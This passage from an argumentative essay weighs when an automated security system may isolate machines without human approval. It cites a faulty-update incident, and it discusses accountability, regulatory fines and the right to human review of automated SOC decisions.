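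The cost rule and the breakout figures together support containing an office laptop immediately, because delay would probably do more harm than a mistake, but phoning someone before shutting down a critical server. People who want approval for both can reply that small actions add up. Isolating one laptop by mistake is a nuisance, but a faulty rule that isolates 5,000 in a minute would stop the company's work, and an attacker might trigger it on purpose. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 showed how quickly one vendor's error can reach millions of machines. Limiting how many machines the system may isolate in an hour would meet much of this objection, but it would also slow the response to an attack that really had reached 5,000 machines.

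The legal evidence suggests that Knight's principle that accountability cannot be transferred does not require someone to decide each case. Regulators have fined companies for neglected alerts without needing to find an analyst who misjudged one, and organisations may set criteria for handling events in advance. Knight's side can reply that a fine does not give the people affected an explanation. An employee whose salary details are for sale wants to know why the SOC ignored the login, and "it met our closure criteria" explains very little if no one ever looked at it. The right to human intervention in European data protection law gives this view some support. But a person can reopen the case and explain the decision afterwards, if the system kept its searches, its results and the rule it applied.
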